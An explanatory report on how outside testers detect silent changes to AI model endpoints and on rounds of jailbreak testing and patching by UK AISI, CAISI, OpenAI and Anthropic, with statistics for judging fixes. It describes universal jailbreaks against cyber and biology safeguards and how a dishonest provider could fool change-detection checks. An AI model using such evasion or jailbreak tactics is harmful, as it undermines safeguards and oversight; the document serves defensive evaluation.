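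The rank test uses ordinary prompts, which makes it hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. It also ignores some trivial differences that can trigger the MMD test. One provider's answers lacked the space at the beginning, and the MMD test flagged that endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it in only 21% of trials. Most external testers can't use the rank test before a release, though, because they don't have the model's weights. The developer could generate the local answers for them, but then the test would depend on the developer running the right checkpoint.

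### Token probabilities and near-ties

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which provide far more information than the chosen token does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log-probabilities. Because the values vary slightly between identical requests, the method averages them over several requests. It then takes the average difference between two periods and uses random shuffling to judge whether that difference is too large to be noise.

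In tests on five small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The method was worse at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, for a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly tests. A 5% significance level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms, so they reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19. Such a strict rule must miss many small changes. They suggest trying CUSUM charts,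 which add up small deviations over time until the total passes a limit.

No provider confirmed any of the 37. Two of the four that the researchers contacted declined to share details, and the other two didn't reply.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. An external tester could ask for log-probabilities in the access agreement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection*, by the same team and two new co-authors, introduces the border-input method for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. With the model's randomness setting at zero, tiny fluctuations in the computation decide which one appears, so the answer varies when the prompt is repeated. If the weights change even slightly, one token usually becomes more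 likely than the other and the answer stops varying.

The tester finds these prompts, called border inputs, by sending many random short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. After the tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, each check takes only 15 requests, three per input. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of a provider that had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one.

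| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed check prompts | Answers a program can score | About 390 to notice a fall from 50% to 40% | Changes outside the prompts' subjects |
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers, or the weights | 250, up to 50 tokens each | Small changes in numerical precision |
| Picking from a list | 5,000 earlier answers | 250, a word or so each | Some changes of settings or system prompt |
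| Rank test | The weights | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | 8-bit quantisation |
| Log-probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | About 10, one token each | Light fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | A search, often under 1,500 requests | 15, one token each | Endpoints with no near-ties |

The harmless prompts in these experiments probably wouldn't reveal a stricter biology classifier, because the letter "x" contains nothing for it to flag. Safeguard testers need their own daily set of requests, ranging from plainly harmless to plainly prohibited, with several close to the line. A small change in a classifier's threshold should show up first in those close to the line. For a capability test with the classifiers off, 15 border-input requests a day would probably be the better choice.

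### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't identify which component changed, because new weights, an edited system prompt and a different type of chip can all shift the same probabilities. A tester with endpoints for both the safeguarded and the reduced-refusal versions can narrow down the cause. If the answers change on both, the cause is probably something the versions share, such as the serving software. If they change only on the safeguarded version, the safeguards are the more likely cause. Only the developer can say why the change happened, and it may need to investigate first.

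An alarm, or the lack of one, also doesn't show which version other people are getting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and found that none let outsiders confirm that an answer came from the version in the published safety evaluation. None disclosed in its answers how it had routed a request. Of the seven companies that also run a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. An external tester's endpoint may be separate from the ones other people use.

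Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. Suppose a fault like Anthropic's affects 16% of requests and cuts the pass rate on those from 50% to 40%. The overall rate falls only to 48.4%, and detecting that drop takes about 15,300 prompts in each sample, compared with 390 if the fault affected every request. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of answers comes from a second model, but only if they already have answers from that model, and so far they have done this only in simulations.

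A dishonest provider could create such a mixture deliberately, or recognise the check prompts and send them to the original model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses both tactics. A developer that has invited testers has less reason to cheat than a reseller trying to save money on chips. But it might store and reuse answers to repeated prompts to save computation, which would also hide a change. Testers can guard against this by collecting answers to some extra prompts on the first day, then not sending those prompts again until an alarm or the end of testing.

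When the checks find nothing, the tester can report the smallest change they would probably have caught, for example "a fall of ten percentage points, with 80% power". If a second sample confirms an alarm, the tester should save the raw answers, ask the developer what happened, and start a new set of results. If the last clean check was on Monday evening and the alarm came on Tuesday evening, the tester can't tell which version produced Tuesday's attempts unless the developer can say when the change happened.

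## Testing in rounds while the developer patches

In a joint safeguard test, the developer makes many of its changes in response to the tester's findings. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said in News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that his team shares its results with the company, which then tries to fix the problem and reports back.

### The repair cycle

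The cycle has five steps: probe, report, reproduce, patch and retest.

Testers can start with a version of the system that has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it as the defences increased. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let testers see their classifiers' output during the test, so testers can tell immediately whether a change to an attack has helped.

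A useful report contains the whole attack, since a summary may omit the detail that made it work. OpenAI asks its private testers for complete attack trajectories so that its staff can reproduce the attacks. The report should also identify the configuration tested and state how often the attack succeeded.

Reproducing an unreliable attack can take many tries. If an attack works 30% of the time and the developer runs it five times, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that every attempt fails, and the developer may wrongly conclude that an earlier patch has already stopped it. With ten attempts, that chance falls to 3%. If all ten fail, the developer may be running a different configuration from the tester's, which both of them need to know.

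The developer then has to decide which findings to fix first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked whether a jailbreak worked on several prohibited requests, then ran it on long hacking benchmarks. The second check matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it.

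Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A finding can therefore become less severe between rounds even if the developer hasn't patched anything. If testers and developers agreed on such a severity scale before a test, a developer would find it harder to dismiss an awkward finding as minor.

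After the patch, someone reruns the attack, tries variations on it and checks that the system still allows legitimate work. In the documented campaigns, the developer often did this instead of the tester who had found the problem.

The length of the testing window limits the number of rounds. Suppose each round takes three working days and each patch takes two. Two rounds with a patch between them take eight days, and three rounds with two patches take 13. In a ten-day window, the tester can therefore complete two rounds, using the second to check the first patch. If the second round also finds a jailbreak, the developer has just enough time to patch it, but the tester has no time to check that patch.

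### OpenAI's campaigns of 2025

UK AISI and OpenAI had longer, working from May to August 2025 on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work continued through the release of both products. The two teams met about once a week, according to OpenAI, and UK AISI also dealt directly with OpenAI's technical staff.

OpenAI built special configurations in response to UK AISI's results and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. When a classifier stops a request early, testers can't tell whether the monitor behind it would also have caught the request.

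Some of the dozen or more vulnerability reports concerned the product around the model. UK AISI found configurations in which malicious content could get in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these gaps. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI found as a test set to measure and improve its monitors.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Testers still found universal jailbreaks towards the end, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. The testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans, whereas an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

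Counting flags is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a protection that is off during the test, but an attacker who spread the work over many accounts might last longer than estimated.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 was closer to a conventional security audit. CAISI first used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Further analysis led to an attack that worked about half the time. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI.

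OpenAI fixed the problem in only one business day, probably because the attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often remove with a specific change. OpenAI does not mention in its account that CAISI reran the attack after the fix.

### Successive classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's work with CAISI and UK AISI began as consultations and grew over about a year into ongoing testing. The institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. During critical phases, Anthropic was in daily contact with them.

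In September 2025, Anthropic described five groups of findings. It had patched the weaknesses in one group and improved its detection and filtering in response to two others. A universal jailbreak in the fourth led Anthropic to redesign the whole safeguard architecture. The fifth included a universal jailbreak so recent that Anthropic was still using it to improve the safeguards.

If testers get past each patch with a small variation on the previous attack, the next attack will probably exploit the same underlying weakness, and a redesign makes more sense than another patch of the same kind. But a new design can have new faults, so it needs a full round of testing, not just a rerun of known attacks. Anthropic kept giving the institutes its latest systems, which made such testing possible. It published no figures comparing the old design with the new one.

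### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

UK AISI could not complete the cycle with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The universal jailbreak it had found in six hours also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many exchanges. OpenAI responded with several updates, but the configuration fault prevented UK AISI from checking the last one.

OpenAI says campaigns by other outside testers helped confirm that later configurations better resisted jailbreak strategies seen earlier. The final launch configuration blocked every "verified high-severity" cyber jailbreak from those campaigns.

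This evidence is useful but covers only the jailbreaks found in those campaigns. OpenAI reported that it had updated the safeguards after UK AISI's jailbreak. It probably tried the jailbreak again, but it didn't report whether the jailbreak still worked.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was almost the opposite case. Its cyber classifiers matter especially because the underlying model is far better at cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8. When the classifiers detect a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, according to Anthropic.

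UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5, so its results clearly apply to the safeguards in that version. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to several malicious steps in a row, carried out with tools, but it did not get the model to complete a long attack, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. UK AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against comparing the time and effort with its tests of other models. Anthropic planned to continue the work with UK AISI after release.

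Other testers attacked different configurations:

- Trajectory Labs spent five days getting the system to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It was attacking an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, attached to Opus 4.8.
- 10a Labs also used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, and failed to create ransomware in 20 hours.
- An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on the launch version. The model complied with none of its single requests for help with cyberattacks.

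Testing new safeguards on a substitute model can be practical, particularly if the new model isn't ready. But the first layer of Fable's safeguards monitors the model's internal activity, which differs between models, so results with Opus 4.8 might not fully apply to Fable.

Anthropic also ran a public bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding faults. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks, but no universal one. UK AISI found what seems to be a broader jailbreak in a few hours. Hours spent attacking a system are therefore a poor measure of its strength unless readers also know who the attackers were and what access they had.

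The cycle continued after release. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after an interruption, it invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks and warned that it might change its classifiers in response to feedback.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had four private companies and UK AISI test GPT-5.6. The companies began on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, while OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards in response to their findings. UK AISI carried out several rounds of its own testing.

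On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI started with a limited release to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. The private companies were therefore still testing at least a week after the first partners got the model.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. For these rounds, OpenAI had also given the testers the exact wording of its policies.

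By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI was more definite about the private companies' findings, saying it had mitigated all of them before launch. It did not report that UK AISI or the companies had confirmed the fixes.

This result was less encouraging than the one in 2025, when biology jailbreaks had become harder to find by the end of the campaign. One possible reason is that harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate work. UK AISI's testers had also had another year to improve. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but that every system could still be broken. So safeguards can improve a great deal even if testers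 still find jailbreaks in every round.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI first reran known cyber jailbreaks and tried systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. When OpenAI searched for new methods, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and was still testing them when it released the model. It also had a 24-hour response programme for new findings.

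Four private companies also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6's because the tests differed. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unblock prohibited behaviour, and OpenAI then measured how much it reduced the model's abilities. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak counted as universal if it produced prohibited answers to several requests, and OpenAI ran the longer benchmarks afterwards.

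The testers may also have had less information for Astra than for GPT-5.6, where they could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer. OpenAI mentions only that Astra's testers got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards.

Some of the improvement was probably real. Without the surrounding classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because attacker models had designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models. UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, also tested Astra, but OpenAI's account of the jailbreak tests includes no results from UK AISI.

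### Who confirmed the fixes

| Campaign | What testers attacked | What the developer changed | Who confirmed the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI and OpenAI, May–August 2025 | Biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Product settings, policy enforcement, classifier training | UK AISI judged the full system substantially stronger |
| CAISI and OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent after release | Fixed the flaws within one business day | OpenAI |
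| CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic, about a year to September 2025 | Successive classifiers for Claude models | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Anthropic, while the institutes kept testing newer versions |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber safeguards | Several updates | OpenAI and other outside testers, for the jailbreaks from their campaigns. UK AISI could not check |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber safeguards, including the launch version | Updated an earlier version that Trajectory Labs had tested | No published retest of UK AISI's findings |
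| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Cyber safeguards (UK AISI), cyber and biology safeguards (private companies) | Mitigations for reported jailbreaks | OpenAI. UK AISI expected similar jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber and biology safeguards | Mitigations for jailbreaks that OpenAI found itself | OpenAI, with tests continuing after release |

The 2025 biology campaign produced the clearest outside judgement of a repaired system, though the account of it comes from OpenAI. The campaign was unusually long and not tied to one launch, so UK AISI had time to test the system again after OpenAI changed it.

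Where the table lists only the developer, the tester may have rerun the attack without anyone publishing the result. A sentence in the system card giving only the tester, the date and the outcome would settle this and reveal little to attackers.

### Whether rounds find more than a single test

Both companies argue that sustained work finds faults a single test would miss. OpenAI says ongoing collaborations can go deeper and be more valuable than one-off evaluations before release. Anthropic also values single evaluations, but says longer collaboration lets outside teams learn the system well and find more complex vulnerabilities.

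UK AISI's own statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is more limited. In it, the institute credits the companies' in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and looks forward to more joint work, but does not compare testing in rounds with one-off tests.

The companies can cite ChatGPT Agent in their favor, but the case mainly supports giving testers more time. CAISI would have missed the serious attack if it had stopped after finding two apparently useless flaws. It might have found the same attack on a frozen system, because it discovered it through further analysis and not by studying a patch.

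The testing of GPT-5.6 is better evidence for testing in rounds. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had changed the system in response to earlier ones, which a single test could not have shown. But none of these campaigns compared testing in rounds with attacking one fixed version, using equally skilled teams and the same number of hours. So it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rounds and how much from extra time, better access and growing experience.

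Private testers also gain from experience. OpenAI says its regular red-teamers learn its policies and safeguards over several launches, so they don't start from scratch with each model. A newcomer might spend much of a short test learning what a returning tester already knows.

### Whether rounds weaken independence

Critics are more concerned with what happens after the last round. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer about GPT-5.5, objected that the public was relying on "a private company grading its own homework". He accepted that monitoring and account bans added protection, but argued that no developer should decide alone whether its model is safe to release. He also complained that companies don't have to act on what outside testers tell them.

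When a round finds a jailbreak, the developer patches it, and the patch needs another round of testing. If every round finds something, as with GPT-5.6, the process has no natural end. The developer eventually stops because it wants to release the model, and outside testers may never have checked the last patch. A one-off test that finds something worth fixing also leads to a patch that outside testers may never check.

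Testers who have spent months helping to repair a system may judge it too kindly, especially if they depend on the developer for access to the next one. The published results give little sign of this. UK AISI reported universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI published the institute's expectation that more would follow. But outsiders would probably never know if a tester had softened a finding in private.

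The developer also influences what counts as a finding. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. When OpenAI reports that it blocked all "verified high-severity" jailbreaks, the result depends on which jailbreaks it could verify and which it considered severe. It would help to also publish the total number of reported jailbreaks and how many of them the developer rejected or rated as less severe.

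Dividing the work between two teams is one way to keep the benefits of rounds. One team could attack the system and help repair it over several weeks, and a second, uninvolved team could test the final version. The second team would have no stake in the repairs, but it would know less about the system and might miss faults that the first team would find. Ideally, the first team would also rerun its attacks on the final version.

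If there is time for only one of these checks, the rerun is more practical, because the first team already has the attacks and a working connection. It would show whether the known attacks still worked, but not whether the system could resist new ones. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI would have needed a correctly configured copy of the final system and perhaps a day.

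## Judging whether a patch worked

When a developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, its evidence could be anything from one engineer's opinion to weeks of failed attacks. There are roughly four levels:

| Evidence | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The developer says it has fixed the jailbreak | Outsiders can't tell what the developer checked |
| The known attack fails in a regression test | A variation on the attack may still work |
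| The original finders fail with fresh attempts | They may have run out of time or ideas |
| New testers fail with fresh attempts | They may be less skilled, or know less about the system |

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 includes the first three kinds of evidence, and they support different conclusions. OpenAI stated that it had mitigated everything the private companies found. Its best automated attack failed in a regression test. But UK AISI made new attempts after OpenAI had responded to its earlier reports, and it found universal jailbreaks in every round.

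Attempts by new testers are harder to arrange because the private firms that test for OpenAI have usually worked with it before. Complete newcomers may fail because they know too little, so they should get the first team's reports and the same access that team had.

### What a regression test can miss

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about a year of computing on 80 chips, to search for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. The best attack's success rate fell from 10.0% to 0% after mitigations. The attack barely reduced the model's abilities. When blocking was off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the attack and 83.6% without it.

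The fall to 0% is a real improvement, but OpenAI had used this attack to decide what to strengthen, so the result mainly shows that OpenAI had solved the problem it was working on. It doesn't contradict UK AISI's results, which may come from different configurations, but someone who saw only the 0% would have been far too optimistic.

Suppose 20 jailbreaks can get past a system and testers have found one. A narrow patch blocks only that one and leaves 19, while a broad patch also blocks nine others and leaves ten. In the regression test, the known jailbreak has a 0% success rate after either patch, so testers can tell the patches apart only by trying new attacks.

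A patch can be too narrow, teaching a classifier or model to recognise an attack's wording but not the harmful request inside it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. Published attacks have worked by rephrasing a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between the success rates of known and new attacks.

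Testers can narrow this gap by varying the known attacks, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra. If every variation fails, that is much stronger evidence that the patch worked than if a single rerun attack fails. But OpenAI's search for new techniques still found more jailbreaks. The criterion was also fairly lenient, since an attack that got some prohibited help from the model counted as a failure unless it produced a working exploit.

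A regression test needs enough attempts, just as reproducing an unreliable attack does. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the patch, testers need to see it fail 29 times in a row, because a shorter streak would occur more than 5% of the time even if the patch did nothing. If the attack worked half the time, five failures in a row are enough.

Regression tests are still worth running after every change because they take little effort, and if the old attack works as often as before, the patch has failed. They also catch old vulnerabilities that return, for instance when a developer loosens a classifier that was refusing too many harmless questions. OpenAI says the purpose of its regression tests for Astra is to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered".

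The same run should include harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything passes every regression test. Astra did reasonably well on both counts. In OpenAI's biology tests of the model without its surrounding classifiers, it responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it didn't refuse fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%.

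### How a set of test prompts wears out

Developers often turn successful attacks into a permanent test set, as OpenAI did with UK AISI's biology jailbreaks in 2025. The set becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose or improve a patch.

Choosing between patches by their scores on the same prompts can make the chosen patch look better than it is, even if nobody trains on those prompts. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate patches, each of which would let through 10% of new attacks. The developer tests them all on the same 200 attack prompts and keeps the one that lets through the fewest. By luck, some candidates will let through more than 20 attacks and some fewer. If their errors are independent, the chosen patch will let through only about 12 on average, or 6%. On 200 new prompts, it would let through about 10%.

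Training on the failures makes a retest on the same prompts more misleading. If 20 of 200 prompts get past a classifier and the developer trains it to block those 20, the attack success rate on the original prompts falls from 10% to 0%, but the rate for new attacks might fall only from 10% to 9%.

Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of data. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed the general problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Researchers commonly hold back part of their data to check their conclusions. If they use the result of each check to decide what to try next, their conclusions gradually come to fit the quirks of the held-back data too. In a simulation with random data, repeated checks made a worthless prediction rule look better than chance. Dwork and colleagues proposed limiting what each check reveals, partly by adding random noise to the answers.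 An external tester could similarly tell the developer only whether a patch had passed an agreed threshold, not which prompts got through.

A simpler remedy is to withhold some prompts from the developer. For example, a tester with eight families of attack, each containing 50 prompts, might give the developer four families and hold back the other four.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
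| 200 prompts the developer has seen | 30% | 2% |
| 200 held-back prompts | 30% | 18% |

The patch worked on both sets, but much better on the attacks the developer had seen. The 18% is the better estimate of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. If the tester had split all 400 prompts at random instead of holding back whole families, each half would have contained prompts closely related to those in the other, and the two scores after the patch would have been misleadingly similar.

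OpenAI used this idea for Astra. Half the jailbreak prompts in its fixed sets came from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns and were "quite different" from those used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is good evidence that the improvement goes beyond memorised attacks. But OpenAI controlled both the training and the test, and could use the results to guide its next round of training. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain held-back sets under controlled access.

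Held-back prompts also become less useful over time, though more slowly. If one reveals a dangerous vulnerability, the tester should report it so that the developer can fix it, then write a replacement prompt. Sometimes the whole set needs replacing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, where test material might have entered the training data. It built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently.

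### What zero successes can rule out

The rule of thumb for a test with no successes, three divided by the number of attempts, comes from a short calculation. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

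*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and with a universal jailbreak, one success may be enough.

Showing that a patch reduced an already low rate takes far more attempts. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts on each version. Fewer prompts can still give useful evidence if none succeeds. A run of 520 prompts with no successes is about 14 times as likely at a success rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so for rare failures a clean run of this size is little help in judging whether the patch worked.

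All these calculations assume independent attempts, and attempts by a red team usually aren't independent, for two reasons.

The first is that many attempts are variations on one idea. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, a standard correction from survey statistics. If attempts come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then *n* attempts are worth roughly

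*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Take 300 attempts made up of 30 ideas with ten variations each. If *ρ* is 0.1, they are worth about 158 independent attempts, and zero successes leaves a rate of up to about 1.9% instead of 1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the limit rises to about 5%. These are approximations, and Kaur recommends a model that handles the grouping directly for the final report.

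The other reason is that skilled testers learn as they go. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last answer, has in Kaur's view run one trial and not 100. Another trial would mean starting again with a different person and no shared notes. By this count, small numbers of campaigns rule out very little:

| Independent campaigns, all failures | Chance that the next one succeeds could still be |
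| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |

Four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra. Even if they were equally skilled and worked independently, that result would be compatible with a fifth such firm having a one-in-two chance of finding one. The actual chance may have been lower. OpenAI also had evidence from its regression tests and automated searches, and a purely statistical limit doesn't account for how hard each firm tried.

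A failed campaign is stronger evidence that a patch worked if the same testers would probably have broken an unpatched system. Kaur calls for a positive control, a test of the same method on a system known to be vulnerable. For a patch, the obvious control is the old version. Suppose a team would break the old version 90% of the time and an effectively patched version 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail if the patch worked as if it did nothing (90% against 10%). If the team would break the old version just 30% of the time, failure is only about 1.3 times as likely if the patch worked (90% against 70%).

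Keeping old versions available also helps developers judge whether a patch worked. Half of the new testers could attack the old version and half the patched one, without knowing which they had. If neither group succeeded, developers would learn little about the patch, because the testers might have lacked the skill or time to break either version.

More attempts can't correct for testing the wrong attacks. The limits apply only to attackers who choose their methods as the testers did, so someone with a new technique might succeed on the first try.

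### Reliability growth models

Engineers in other fields have long tested products that change during testing. They run a machine or program until it fails, fix the fault and resume testing. Reliability growth models use the times of these failures to estimate how quickly the product is improving.

*Bayesian Reliability Analysis of the Power Law Process* (2020) traces one widely used model to work by Duane in 1964 and Crow in 1974. The expected number of faults found after *t* hours of testing is

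*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*

Here *λ* sets the overall scale and *β* shows whether the fixes are helping. If *β* is below 1, faults become rarer as testing continues. If *β* equals 1, faults appear at a constant rate and the fixes have made no difference. If *β* is above 1, the product is getting worse.

With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the expected number of faults is the square root of the hours, so 100 hours yield 10 faults. The rate of discovery at that point is

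*λβt*^(*β* − 1) = 0.5 / √100 = 0.05 faults per hour,

so testers can expect the next fault after about 20 more hours. After 400 hours they would have found 20 faults, and the expected wait would be about 40 hours. A developer and a tester could use this to agree on a stopping rule, such as continuing until the expected wait exceeds 100 hours.

Testers can estimate *β* from their own records. If they found five faults in the first 25 hours and ten in the first 100, the number of faults doubled while the time quadrupled, so *β* = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. But ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.24 to 0.85. A quiet period isn't conclusive either, because even if the statistical model is exactly right, there is a 39% chance of finding no faults in the 20 hours after the tenth.

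In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) applied models of this kind to self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, the times when the system or the backup driver decided that the driver should take over, and adjusted for the distance driven. The companies were presumably changing their software throughout, so the problem resembles testing an unfinished model.

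Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Standard growth models fitted these companies' data adequately. Hong and colleagues also used a more flexible curve because none of the three models they tried fitted the data from Pony AI, whose early disengagements all came from two cars that had driven very little. They suggest that the approach could work for other AI systems if researchers define time and failure appropriately.

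Jailbreaks are a harder case, because roads don't study a car's weaknesses and look for new ones. Several assumptions of the models fail or become doubtful when the faults are jailbreaks:

- **Testing resembles real use.** *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) lists this among the basic ideas of software reliability engineering. Red teams deliberately look for unusual inputs, and often have information that real attackers lack.
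- **Past discoveries don't affect the next one.** The models treat the number of faults found in one period as independent of what testers found before. A red team that finds one jailbreak will often use it to find several more within hours.
- **An hour of testing always searches equally hard.** Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If testers become twice as productive while the safeguards become twice as hard to break, the discovery rate stays the same and the patches appear useless.
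- **Each fault is distinct, and fixing it creates no others.** A reworded jailbreak could count as a new fault or an old one. A patch can also open a new hole, and a complete redesign, like Anthropic's in 2025, makes the earlier record largely irrelevant.

Many growth models also assume a finite number of faults, as *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes in a review of methods for forecasting failures in machine-learning services. This assumption is plausible for a program with a fixed amount of code, but much less so for a system that accepts any text, since attackers can phrase a request in countless ways.

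The power law doesn't limit the number of faults, but its discovery rate falls towards zero. A variant in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007), developed for a supercomputer at Los Alamos, lets the rate level off above zero. This seems a better description of safeguards that improve but never become unbreakable. Suppose we add a constant 0.02 jailbreaks per hour to the rate in the earlier example, so that it can't fall below that level. After 10,000 hours, the simple model predicts a wait of 200 hours for the next jailbreak, while the model with the added constant predicts 40 hours.

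A growth model probably can't predict how long a safeguard will hold, but it can serve as a rough check on a long campaign. If jailbreaks keep arriving at the same pace after five rounds of patches, the developer should explain why it thinks the system is getting stronger. The pace could have held steady because the attackers got better, which testers could check by trying their new attacks on an old version. If discoveries slow down, the safeguards may have improved or the testers may have run out of ideas, and a new team could help tell which.

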